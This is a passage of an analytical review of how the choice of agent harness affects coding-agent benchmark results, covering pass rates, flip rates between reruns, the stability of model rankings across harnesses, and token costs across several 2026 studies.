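Liu and Han divided the usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified into two sets. The hard set has the 45 tasks that annotators judged hardest, estimating that each would take more than an hour. Liu and Han expected the harness to matter most on these. The large set has the remaining 447 tasks, enough to reveal smaller differences. All seven models attempted the hard set, and four attempted the large set. The table gives the number of hard tasks solved in each run.

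| Hard tasks solved, out of 45 | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 15, 13 | 11, 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 14 (of 44) | 17, 18 | 19 (of 43), 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 22 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18, 18 | 20, 18 | 22, 19 |
| HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 26, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 21, 20 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 |

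Each of the three harnesses comes first with two of the seven models, and two harnesses tie on the seventh. Averaged over all seven models, the harnesses are within 1.5 points of one another. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent seemed to have an 11-point lead over OpenCode after the first run, but in the second run all three harnesses solved 24 tasks.

Liu and Han also found that, on the hard tasks, the median rerun and the median harness swap each flipped 13% of the outcomes, while changing only the model flipped 26%. In other studies too, many outcomes flipped between reruns even though the overall score barely changed. When Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent six times in 2024, its pass rate stayed between 17.3% and 18.7%, but it solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of the same setup whose overall scores had a standard deviation of less than one point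 on a 100-point scale, although half of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others.

The harness could still matter even if changing it flips as many task results as rerunning the same one. Reruns should flip results in both directions about equally, while a better harness could cause the same number of flips, mostly from failure to success. So Liu and Han checked whether, when only one of two harnesses solved a task in the first run, the same one did so in the second. In 12 cases, all with the Qwen models, only one of the two harnesses solved the task in each run. It was the same harness both times in five cases and a different one in seven, which looks like chance.

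But this check is weak. When Liu and Han swapped the two Qwen models instead, the same model won both times in 10 of 15 cases, and chance alone would match or exceed that about 30% of the time. The two models are more than 8 points apart on the large set in Claude Code, so if the check can't confirm that difference, it could easily miss a smaller one between harnesses.

The pass rates on the large set are better evidence, because they put limits on the size of the effect. For each model and each pair of harnesses, Liu and Han calculated a 90% confidence interval for the difference in pass rate. In eight of the twelve comparisons, the whole interval lay between −5 and +5 points, so a larger difference in either direction is unlikely. The other four all involve OpenCode with one of the Qwen models. Claude Code sends the most text at every step and mini-SWE-agent sends the least, yet the average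 difference between them over the four models was only 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

These bounds are less informative when a model solves nearly every task. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 358 of 391 tasks in all three harnesses and 15 in none, so the results differed between harnesses on only 18 tasks. Claude Code was about 2 points ahead. A harder benchmark might have shown a wider gap or no gap at all.

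Liu and Han found much the same on other kinds of work, although they tried only one model on most of it. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses scored within 2 points of one another on 400 spreadsheet tasks. On 150 data-analysis questions, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next. They also compared versions of Claude Code, using Claude Opus 5 on the hard tasks. The normal version solved 35 or 36, the version without file-editing tools solved 36 or 37, and the version without the shell solved 34. A release from a year earlier also solved 34 and cost less than half as much, mainly because it doesn't turn on the model's extended reasoning by default.

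### Six flips in 45 tasks

At a flip rate of 13%, two runs disagree on about six of the 45 hard tasks. Suppose one run used harness A and the other harness B. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired pass/fail results, uses only the six flips, because the 39 tasks on which the runs agree don't show which harness is better. If the harnesses were equally good, each flip would independently favour A with probability one half.

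If A wins four flips and B wins two, A has solved two more tasks, a lead of 4.4 points. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

p = 2 × (1 + 6 + 15) / 2⁶ = 44/64 = 0.69

The numbers in brackets are how many ways B can win none, one or two of the six. Equally good harnesses would produce a split at least as uneven as 4 to 2 more than two-thirds of the time, so A's lead is no evidence that A is better.

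If A wins all six flips, its lead is 13.3 points and the probability is

p = 2 × 1 / 2⁶ = 2/64 = 0.031

This is below 0.05, the usual threshold for calling a result significant. With six flips, all six must go the same way to meet that threshold, since a split of 5 to 1 gives 0.22. Five flips are too few, because even if all five go the same way, the result is 0.0625.

Liu and Han calculated that, at the flip rate they observed, a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a true difference of about 13 points only half the time. Even the largest possible difference would reach significance in only 62% of such experiments. With 447 tasks, an experiment would detect a difference of 5.2 points 80% of the time.

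McNemar's test already allows for random variation between runs, so one run of each harness is a valid experiment if it has enough tasks. But making many comparisons and remembering only the striking ones can mislead. On DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's first attempt at the large set, the best and worst harnesses differed by only 0.2 points. On the second, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points (p = 0.008, or 0.024 after correcting for three comparisons). The second run alone would have suggested a harness effect, but over both runs the lead was 1.8 points and not significant.

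### Two exceptions, in opposite directions

With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode solved 70.1% of the large set, compared with 78.2% for Claude Code and 79.3% for mini-SWE-agent. A gap of 8 or 9 points on this many tasks is well beyond chance. Liu and Han think part of the gap comes from the 32,000-token limit on each reply. The model sometimes reasoned for so long that it hit the limit before requesting a tool. When this happened, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode ended the attempt. OpenCode ended 34 tasks this way and failed 33 of them. In 32 of the 34, the agent had not changed any code.

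If the limit caused these failures, raising it should prevent some of them. Liu and Han took 73 tasks on which OpenCode had hit the limit in at least one version and ran each twice with the old limit and twice with one four times as high. Successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). They also gave OpenCode the same prompt to continue that Claude Code uses, and the success rate on the affected tasks rose from 58.5% to 63.4%. That difference could also be due to chance, partly because the model hit the limit far less often when they ran those tasks again.

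Two other results support the explanation. When Liu and Han left out the tasks on which either harness had hit a limit, OpenCode's deficit against Claude Code fell from 7.9 points to 3.4. In the later version of Harness-Bench, which set the output limit as high as each model allowed, Qwen3.8-27B scored higher in OpenCode than in any of the six other harnesses, though the tasks were very different. The output limit probably explains a good part of the deficit, and the cause of the rest is unknown.

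The opposite exception is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks. It solved 27 in both OpenCode runs, but 21 and 20 in the mini-SWE-agent runs. This gives OpenCode a lead of 14 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 23. On the large set, the same two harnesses were less than 2 points apart. The 14-point lead is the largest of 21 differences on the hard tasks, and the largest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. Still, OpenCode's position relative to the other two harnesses varied between models more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.013 and 0.019, uncorrected for multiple tests).

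Harness-Bench has a more extreme example. Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, another open-source harness. In Goose, the model repeatedly called a file-reading tool that OpenCode provides but Goose doesn't, and it often failed to adapt when the call was rejected. Other models used Goose's shell to read the files instead. Yao and colleagues found calls to the missing tool in 33 of the 261 attempts they inspected, too few to account for the 39-point gap.

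Evaluators can reasonably treat these as harness effects or as faults to fix. Liu and Han count the cut-off replies against OpenCode, since anyone who installs it with that model and that limit will lose the same tasks. An evaluator who follows METR's guidelines would call them spurious failures and fix the cause before testing. That evaluator will find much smaller harness effects than Liu and Han, even with the same software.

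### How far other experiments agree

Several other comparisons find little difference in accuracy between harnesses, though most are too small to rule out a moderate one. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, by Vats and Golev, covers two models in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, with one attempt at each of 50 tasks. The largest difference between harnesses for the same model was 8 points, with a 95% interval from 0 to 18, which is compatible with either no effect or a very large one.

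*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) compares harnesses and models on the same benchmark. Liu and Han report that its scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses running the same model, and 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness. This suggests that the choice of model matters more, but the two ranges aren't quite comparable, because twelve numbers drawn from a normal distribution span about 40% more, on average, than five. Most of the results also come from single runs. If those runs varied with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a typical figure on SWE-bench Verified, five identical harnesses would span about 3.5 points by chance, leaving little of the 4.9 points to attribute to the harness.

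HarnessTax, by Pan and colleagues (2026), averaged three attempts per task for seven models in Claude Code, Codex CLI and a small harness called pi. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) reports that HarnessTax found the harness affected cost far more than success. However, HarnessTax used only 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, and on one of them the best pairing of model and harness succeeded in 97.8% of its attempts, which left almost no room for a better harness to raise the success rate.

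Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied a single task in depth, in which an agent has to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. They scored the result by AUC, the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They ran six pairings of harness and model 52 times each. The median pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107 between runs, while the best and worst of the six averages differed by only 0.0095. If they had compared two pairings on three runs each, the weaker one would have scored higher between 28% and 44% of the time.

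A standard approximation shows how many runs a reliable comparison needs. To detect a true difference *d* four times in five, when single runs have a standard deviation *σ*, each harness needs about

n ≈ 16 σ² / d²

runs. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a 2-point difference takes 9 runs of each harness and a 1-point difference takes 36, which are also the figures that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite from Bjarnason and colleagues. Halving the difference quadruples the work. For the harness differences in the flight task, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that between 39 and 113 runs of each would be necessary. Hardly anyone runs an agent benchmark that often, so claims about harness gains of 1 or 2 points are mostly unsupported.

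### Why cost varies more than accuracy

A task either passes or fails. One harness may lead a model to the right fix in 50 steps and another in 100, and each earns one pass. The bill includes every step. It also rises faster than the number of steps, because the harness resends the history each time. If the fixed instructions and tool descriptions take up *P* tokens, each step adds *g* tokens to the history, and the agent takes *T* steps, the total input is roughly

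T × P + g × T(T − 1)/2

The first term grows in proportion to the number of steps and the second with its square.

*P* varies widely between harnesses. Liu and Han measured about 16,600 tokens for Claude Code, 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026), which used different releases and counted tokens differently, reports about 12,800 for Claude Code and 11,400 for Codex, but only 240 for a harness with just a shell. A Claude Code user pays for those thousands of tokens again at every step, even when the model needs only one command.

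However, the harness with the shortest prompt doesn't always use the fewest tokens. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent averaged 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent, each adding about 1,040 tokens, and 104 steps in Claude Code, each adding about 1,310. The formula gives roughly 10.4 million input tokens for mini-SWE-agent and 8.7 million for Claude Code, because mini-SWE-agent's extra steps add more tokens than its shorter instructions save. In Liu and Han's runs, mini-SWE-agent did use the most tokens with this model.

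With GLM-5.3-Flash, the order was different. Claude Code used about 6.6 million input tokens per attempt, mini-SWE-agent 3.7 million and OpenCode 1.9 million. Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode. It solved 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode solved 36, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the same tasks, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more than the cheapest. Cost therefore also depends on the combination of model and harness, but the differences in cost are often large enough to measure in a single run.

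The fortyfold difference in tokens that Vats and Golev report is probably much too large. Their figures imply that Goose used about 750 tokens per turn, but a harness that resends its instructions, tool descriptions and history every turn should use far more. They took Goose's total from its own records and the other totals from a different record that includes cached text, and they acknowledge that the accounting may contribute to the gap. In the later version of Harness-Bench, which counts cached input for every harness, the totals for Goose and OpenCode usually differed by no more than about a factor of two, and always by less than a factor of four. Goose used more tokens than OpenCode with two of the ten models.

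Token counts also don't reliably predict cost. Most of what a harness sends at each step repeats the previous step, and providers charge less for repeated text if they still have it in a cache. Cached input costs 29% of the full price from the vendor of GLM-5.3-Flash, but only 3% from the vendor of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Caching can also fail. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated that the same job on the same model cost $0.08 per run through pi and $1.86 through Claude Code, mostly because the service found much less of Claude Code's input in its cache. A different route to the same model could have given a very different ratio.

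A tight token budget can turn a difference in token use between harnesses into a difference in accuracy. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all three of Liu and Han's harnesses solved about 83% of the large set in the first run, with a spread of 0.2 points. Liu and Han then recounted the results, treating every attempt that produced more than about 7,900 output tokens, the median across the three, as a failure. Claude Code's pass rate fell to 53.5%, OpenCode's to 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent's to 33.7%, a spread of about 20 points. The recount is artificial, since an agent that knew about the limit might have worked differently. Lewis (2026), whose experiment Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka describe, found something similar with a small context window, where better management of the history alone raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169.

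### What would settle the disagreement

Liu and Han tested three mature products on the work they were built for, with generous limits. The experiments with the largest gaps included research harnesses, some very new software, and general-purpose assistants connected through adapters. All of these results can be correct. It is still unclear whether the large gaps come from harness design or from a few faults that could be fixed in an afternoon.

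One experiment could answer most of this. It would run six harnesses from both groups, such as Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode, Hermes Agent, GenericAgent and R2E-Gym, on the same tasks with the same four models. With 500 tasks and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, four runs of each combination would be enough to detect a 3-point difference. That comes to 48,000 attempts, fewer than Bjarnason and colleagues have already made. The tasks would have to be harder than SWE-bench Verified, where the best models now solve nearly everything in any decent harness. Part of the experiment would also need repeating with a tight token budget, which may change the answer.

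After the first round, the experimenters would read the failures behind each large gap, repair whatever they could without redesigning the harness, and run everything again. If raising an output limit or rewriting an adapter brought GenericAgent to within a few points of Hermes Agent, faulty setup would explain most of the reported harness effect. If GenericAgent still trailed by 20 points with Qwen 3.6-flash, the harness's design would have to be the reason. So far, only Liu and Han have made such repairs to a popular harness and measured the result, and their 73 tasks were not quite enough to tell whether the main repair had worked.

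## Whether the harness changes which model ranks first

Only the interaction between model and harness can change the order of a leaderboard, so the gap between two harnesses is a poor guide to whether a ranking of models will hold in both. In symbols, each score is

B(M, H) = μ + a(M) + b(H) + c(M, H)

Here μ is the average over the whole grid, a(M) is how far the model's own average lies above or below μ, and b(H) is the same for the harness. The interaction, c(M, H), is whatever remains for that particular pairing. When Models X and Y run in the same harness, their scores differ by

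B(X, H) − B(Y, H) = [a(X) − a(Y)] + [c(X, H) − c(Y, H)]

The harness effect b(H) cancels out when two models are compared on the same harness, but the interaction between model and harness can still reverse their order. This happens more often when the models' average scores are close. Suppose the interactions vary independently with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A model that is 2 points better on average will then score lower in about one harness in six, and a model that is 5 points better in about one in a hundred.

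Over a full grid, the variance of the scores splits the same way, into a model variance σ²_M, a harness variance σ²_H and an interaction variance σ²_MH. A ranking of models is stable across harnesses when σ²_M is much larger than σ²_MH, however large σ²_H is.

### Three models in three harnesses

Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination twice. Their minimal harness keeps the whole history, returns raw error messages and doesn't retry failed tool calls. The improved harness condenses the history, uses fewer and shorter tool descriptions, and retries failed tool calls. The full harness adds a check after every step, detects repeated actions and can return to an earlier checkpoint.

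| Tasks solved (%), average of two runs | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

A different model comes first in each harness. The variance between harnesses for a given model averages 18.48 squared points, which is 7.8 times the average variance between models in a given harness (2.37). Zhang and colleagues also compared each pair of models across each pair of harnesses, and the models changed places in six of the nine comparisons.

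The ratio of 7.8 has little to do with rankings, because both averages include the interaction. Separating it out leaves variances of 16.67 squared points for the harness, 0.56 for the model and 1.81 for the interaction. Almost 90% of the variance is a harness effect that all three models share, so it can't change their order. Rankings depend on how the interaction compares with the model variance. Here it is about three times as large, which would make a ranking from any one of these harnesses nearly worthless.

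But the model variance was bound to be small, because Zhang and colleagues picked models with almost the same score on a public coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6). If GPT-5.4 had scored 15 points lower in every harness, with nothing else changed, the ratio of 7.8 would have been 0.4. Zhang and colleagues limit their thesis to models of comparable strength and don't claim that the ratio is universal. They also concede that "comparable" is hard to define, since the leaderboard they used to establish it has the same harness problem as any other.

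The harness variance was large partly by design too, because the minimal harness was a bare baseline. Agents using it often found a plausible fix but ran out of their 50 steps or lost track of earlier results. Without that harness, the ratio falls to 3.3. Even the full harness may not be strong by current standards. Its best score was 65.5%, whereas mini-SWE-agent has passed 74% on the whole benchmark with other models. All three harnesses also limited each reply to 4,096 tokens, an eighth of the limit that seems to have made OpenCode fail many tasks in Liu and Han's experiment.

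The six reversals are weaker evidence than they look. Three of them depend on a lead of half a point, which is one attempt out of 200. Six is also the maximum, because each of the three pairs of models can produce at most two reversals across three harnesses. If three equally good models finished in random order in each harness, there would be six reversals 47% of the time.

Whether the interaction is real depends on how noisy the scores are. In every one of the nine cells, the two runs were within one point of each other. If this is typical, the noise is tiny and the interaction is much larger than chance would produce. But such close agreement is surprising. At the 13% flip rate that Liu and Han found on hard tasks, two runs on 100 tasks would typically differ by 3 or 4 points, and the chance of all nine pairs agreeing this closely would be less than one in 10,000. Even at a flip rate of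 5%, it would be about one in 400. Zhang and colleagues call these the "final" runs, so the agreement may be partly due to how they chose them.

With a 13% flip rate, noise alone would produce an interaction variance of about 1.4 squared points, close to the 1.81 in the grid. That would be far too little noise to explain the harness effect, but it might be enough to explain the changes in rank.

Zhang and colleagues also report that adding a search tool called WarpGrep reversed the ranking of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro. They treat this as a visible interaction between model and harness, but report that the tool added 2.1 to 2.2 points across models. If both models had the tool, gains that similar could reverse their order only if their scores were already within about a tenth of a point of each other. If only one had it, the comparison was unfair and the reversal was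 an ordinary harness effect.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

A better test needs more models and more kinds of work. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, or HAL, covers nine benchmarks, with tasks ranging from fixing bugs to airline customer service, and tracks cost as well as success. On most benchmarks, it compares a general-purpose harness with one or two built for that kind of task.

On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in HAL's generalist harness. GPT-5, at medium reasoning effort, fell from 46% to 12%. Zhang and colleagues rightly use these figures to show how much a harness matters, but both models lost exactly 34 points, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 led GPT-5 by 22 points in either harness. A third model, o4-mini, lost nearly 48 points, about 14 more than the other two. Of these results, only that 14-point difference, which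 amounts to seven tasks, is evidence that the harness affects some models more than others.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, reanalysed HAL's task-level results, which comprise 29,923 attempts by 54 models in 13 harnesses. (They count one model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models.) They used generalizability theory, which comes from educational and psychological testing. A student's mark depends on the student, the questions and the examiner, and some students suit some examiners. The theory estimates how much each of these contributes to the variance in marks, and uses those estimates to predict how well the ranking would hold with different questions or examiners. In HAL, the harness takes the place of the examiner.

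Because each attempt either passes or fails, Hardy and colleagues modelled the log-odds of success, the logarithm of the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. For a test with n_T tasks and n_H harnesses, the reliability of a ranking of models is

reliability = σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MT/n_T + σ²_MH/n_H + σ²_e/(n_T × n_H))

The new terms are σ²_MT, which measures how much models differ in which tasks suit them, and σ²_e, which covers everything else, including variation between reruns. A reliability of 1 means a new test of the same kind would put the models in the same order, and 0 means the ranking is only noise. The harness variance σ²_H is missing from the formula because it cancels out, as b(H) did above.

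Ranking pairs of a model and a harness requires a different formula. A good harness is a real advantage of the pair, so σ²_H and σ²_MH count as signal, and only variation between tasks counts as noise. The same data can therefore be reliable for one purpose and unreliable for the other, as the central estimates show.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Harnesses | Reliability for pairs | Reliability for models | For models, with unlimited tasks |
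|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing published results) | 45 | 3 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| ScienceAgentBench (scientific data analysis) | 102 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (fixing bugs) | 50 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
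| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| AssistantBench (web research) | 33 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Online-Mind2Web (using websites) | 300 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

If model abilities and measurement errors follow normal distributions, an evaluation with a reliability of 0.84 ranks two randomly chosen models in the right order about 87% of the time. With a reliability of 0.15, it does so about 63% of the time, which isn't much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

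Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well the results from two randomly chosen harnesses would agree if both ran the same models on the same tasks. The estimates range from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. Changing the harness would therefore barely affect the ranking on some benchmarks but largely reorder it on others.

A stable ranking doesn't imply stable scores. A harness that lowers every score by 10 points can change whether a model passes a fixed threshold, which is often the question in safety testing. The reliability calculation for scores therefore puts harness variance back into the denominator as noise. Hardy and colleagues found that the reliability of the scores was close to zero on several of the nine benchmarks.

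### Why more tasks don't help

Hardy and colleagues estimate that adding tasks, the usual remedy for a noisy benchmark, would raise the reliability of any of the nine benchmarks' model rankings by at most about 0.10, even if the number of tasks were unlimited. USACO and Online-Mind2Web are among the less reliable of the nine for ranking models, although they already have about 300 tasks each.

The formula shows why. As n_T grows, every term divided by it shrinks towards zero, and what remains is a ceiling:

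ceiling = σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MH/n_H)

Extra tasks measure more precisely how each model does in the harnesses on hand. They can't reveal how it would do in others. Suppose that the model variance and the interaction variance are equal, so that the ceiling becomes 1/(1 + 1/n_H):

| Harnesses | Highest possible reliability | Two models in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50 | 75% |
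| 2 | 1/(1 + 1/2) = 0.67 | 80% |
| 4 | 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.80 | 85% |

The published reliabilities for models appear to describe a test in a single harness, because they almost equal the agreement between two harnesses, as the formulas predict when n_H is 1. If so, the ceiling of 0.55 on SWE-bench Verified Mini implies an interaction variance about 0.8 times the model variance. A second harness would raise that ceiling to 0.71, whereas unlimited tasks in one harness would improve the reliability by only 0.01. Reaching a ceiling of 0.8 would take one harness on CORE-Bench Hard, three or four on SWE-bench Verified Mini, eight or nine on GAIA and about 22 on Online-Mind2Web.

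Few evaluators will run a benchmark in 22 harnesses, and the estimate behind that number is very uncertain. Each benchmark in HAL has only two or three harnesses, and 11 of the 13 harnesses appear on a single benchmark. The 95% interval for agreement between harnesses on Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577, so the true figure could be negligible or moderate. On USACO, only one of the 13 models ran in both harnesses. With so little overlap, the data can hardly separate a model's ability from its fit with a harness, so the estimates depend heavily on the statistical assumptions.

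The choice of harnesses probably also makes the interaction look larger than it would be in everyday use. A general-purpose harness and a specialist one are likely to differ more than Claude Code and OpenCode do, and comparing them will show whether some models perform well without specialist help while others don't. Similarly, Hardy and colleagues point out that reliability falls when the models are close in ability, even if the benchmark hasn't changed.

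They also fitted all nine benchmarks together, so that estimates for those with little overlap could draw on data from the rest. The estimated interaction variance within a typical benchmark is then about half the model variance, which would put the ceiling for a single harness at about 0.67. This pooled estimate also has a wide margin of error, but it deserves more weight than the alarming estimates for individual benchmarks.

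The pooled fit also estimates each model's ability with the effects of harness and benchmark removed. Hardy and colleagues compared these estimates with rankings from four outside benchmarks and found an average rank correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a plain average of HAL scores. This suggests that models have an ability that carries over from one harness to another, although each comparison involved only 6 to 20 models and none of the four improvements is conclusive by itself. Evaluators can measure this ability better by spreading the same number of tasks across all nine benchmarks instead of using one, which raises the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

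### Whether the leader changes

Even a sizeable interaction between model and harness may change only the middle of the ranking. In Liu and Han's hard-task results, Claude Opus 5.5 came first in every harness, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was second in OpenCode and fourth in mini-SWE-agent.

A small experiment on τ-bench shows a similar pattern. In this benchmark, an agent deals with a customer, played by another model, and has to follow a company's rules. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran three models on 15 retail tasks in each of the four harnesses that come with it. (This is a different team from the one behind the three-by-three grid.)

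| Tasks solved, out of 15 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Few-shot | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Act | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| ReAct | 8 | 7 | 6 |

GPT-4o ties for first in one harness and comes last in another, and its score varies by 27 points across harnesses. The harness accounts for almost four times as much variance as the model. But ReAct is the worst harness for all three models, so much of that variance comes from an effect the models share. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is first or tied for first in every harness, and the interaction between model and harness accounts for only about half as much variance as the model. The models attempted each task only once, so even that interaction may be noise. When Zhang, Motaali and colleagues reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the tool-calling harness, it solved 13 tasks instead of 11, a change as large as most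 of the gaps between models in the table.

A harness can also erase a ranking by making all the models tie. The same team built a benchmark in which an agent collects trade records from a data service that produces errors and duplicates. One harness retries failed requests, removes duplicates and submits the result itself. All seven models the team tested in it submitted the same records and earned a perfect score for accuracy. In a second harness, which leaves those decisions to the model, four models still averaged 1.0, GPT-4o averaged 0.4, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 scored 0. The second harness has its own bias, since part of the score depends on whether a model can copy out and submit a long list of records.

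The ranking of models may be less stable for other properties than for the pass rate. In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested how well coding agents cope when a repository's code is rewritten without changing its behavior. Their software renames variables, swaps the two branches of a condition, inserts code that never runs, and makes other such changes. They ran four models in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on 54 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, with 20 attempts at the original version of each task and 20 at rewritten versions.

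The rewrites lowered the pass rate by up to 6.7 points, and the drop was statistically significant in 6 of the 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B was the most robust model in mini-SWE-agent, where it lost 0.2 points, and the least robust in OpenCode, where it lost 5.2. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 had the largest drop of all in mini-SWE-agent, but it had the smallest drop of the four models in OpenCode. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the combination of model, harness and workload.

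Each combination was run far more often than in most evaluations, but each drop is the difference between two noisy pass rates, and comparing drops adds more noise. At a flip rate of 13%, each drop on SWE-bench Verified has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The 5-point difference between Qwen's two drops is a little over two standard errors, and it is among the most striking of several such contrasts. Three tasks account for about two-thirds of Claude Opus 4.5's 6.7 points. The reversals are therefore only suggestive. On the unaltered tasks, the better harness also depended on the benchmark. Averaged over the four models, mini-SWE-agent succeeded on 89% of attempts on SWE-bench Verified and OpenCode on 81%, but OpenCode led on SWE-bench Pro by 79% to 76%.

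### An experiment that could settle it

Existing studies test either many models in two or three harnesses, or a small grid of models and harnesses with few runs. A decisive study would test every pairing of eight models and eight harnesses on 300 tasks, three times each, for a total of 57,600 attempts. At HAL's average of roughly $1.60 per attempt, it would cost about $90,000.

The experimenters would have to choose the harnesses in advance from those that people use, including both vendors' products and neutral ones, and not add a deliberately weak one. The models should include some close rivals and some that are clearly apart, because the answer is likely to differ between these groups. With a 13% flip rate, noise would give each cell a standard deviation of about 0.85 points, so an interaction with a standard deviation of just 1 point would be detectable.

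If the interaction variance were less than a quarter of the model variance, the ceiling for a single harness would be above 0.8, and a locked-harness design would be good enough for most purposes. If the two variances were equal, a comparable ranking would require at least four harnesses. For models with the closest scores, the experimenters should repeat the runs and count a reversal only if it appears both times.

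They would also need a second benchmark that tests a different kind of work. In Hardy and colleagues' pooled estimates, about 70% of the interaction between model and harness was specific to one benchmark, so a harness that gives a model an advantage at fixing bugs may not give it one at customer service.

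## Whether any harness treats all models alike

A shared harness gives a fair comparison of models only if it helps or hinders them about equally. Even a harness with only a shell can affect models very differently, though it seems the safest choice because every model can write commands and the design suits no particular vendor. When experimenters removed every tool except the shell from one harness, one strong model lost 23 points and another gained almost 4. The first model went from nearly 3 points ahead of the second to 24 points behind.

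*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran that test with its own small harness, changing one part at a time. It used three sizes of Nemotron-3 and one model from another developer, Mistral-Medium-3.5. The standard version of the harness has a shell and tools for reading, searching and editing files. It prompts the model to keep a written plan, trims old history and allows a context window of 128,000 tokens. The table gives pass rates on SWE-bench Verified from single runs.

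| Tasks solved (%) | Nemotron 30B | Nemotron 120B | Nemotron 550B | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 25.2 | 44.0 | 65.8 | 68.6 |
| Shell only | 10.2 | 42.4 | 69.4 | 45.4 |
| No plan | 13.6 | 46.6 | 67.8 | 69.0 |
| No trimming | 24.8 | 40.2 | 59.8 | 67.4 |
| Trimming, 32,000-token window | 21.2 | 42.2 | 55.6 | 63.8 |
| No trimming, 32,000-token window | 9.4 | 11.4 | 6.4 | 12.6 |

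### Missing tools

Without the extra tools, Nemotron 30B still tried to call them, because it had learned such calls in training. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, 66% of its shell-only attempts ended after a call to a missing tool. About a third of Mistral's shell-only attempts on SWE-bench Verified ended before it had edited any file, compared with 1.2% in the standard version. Nemotron 550B seems to have combined several operations in each command, and its cost per task fell by half.

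Fan and colleagues removed the whole set of tools, along with their instructions and automatic checks, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the file-editing format. Epoch AI's harness offers both Anthropic's and OpenAI's style of editing tool, which reduces the risk of giving a model a format it hasn't learned, though another developer's model may have learned neither.

On Terminal-Bench, where most of the work happens in a shell anyway, both strong models scored higher without the extra tools, and Nemotron 550B's lead over Mistral fell from 7.9 points to 6.7. That is a shift of about 1 point, compared with 27 on the other benchmark. Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so its figure is imprecise, but a 27-point shift would have been hard to miss.

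It is reasonable to mark a model down for failing to fix bugs from a shell if people will use it through a shell. But Mistral fixed 116 more bugs once it had ordinary editing tools, which anyone can provide. For a buyer who would provide them, the shell-only score mostly measures a handicap that the evaluator imposed.

### Old history in a small window

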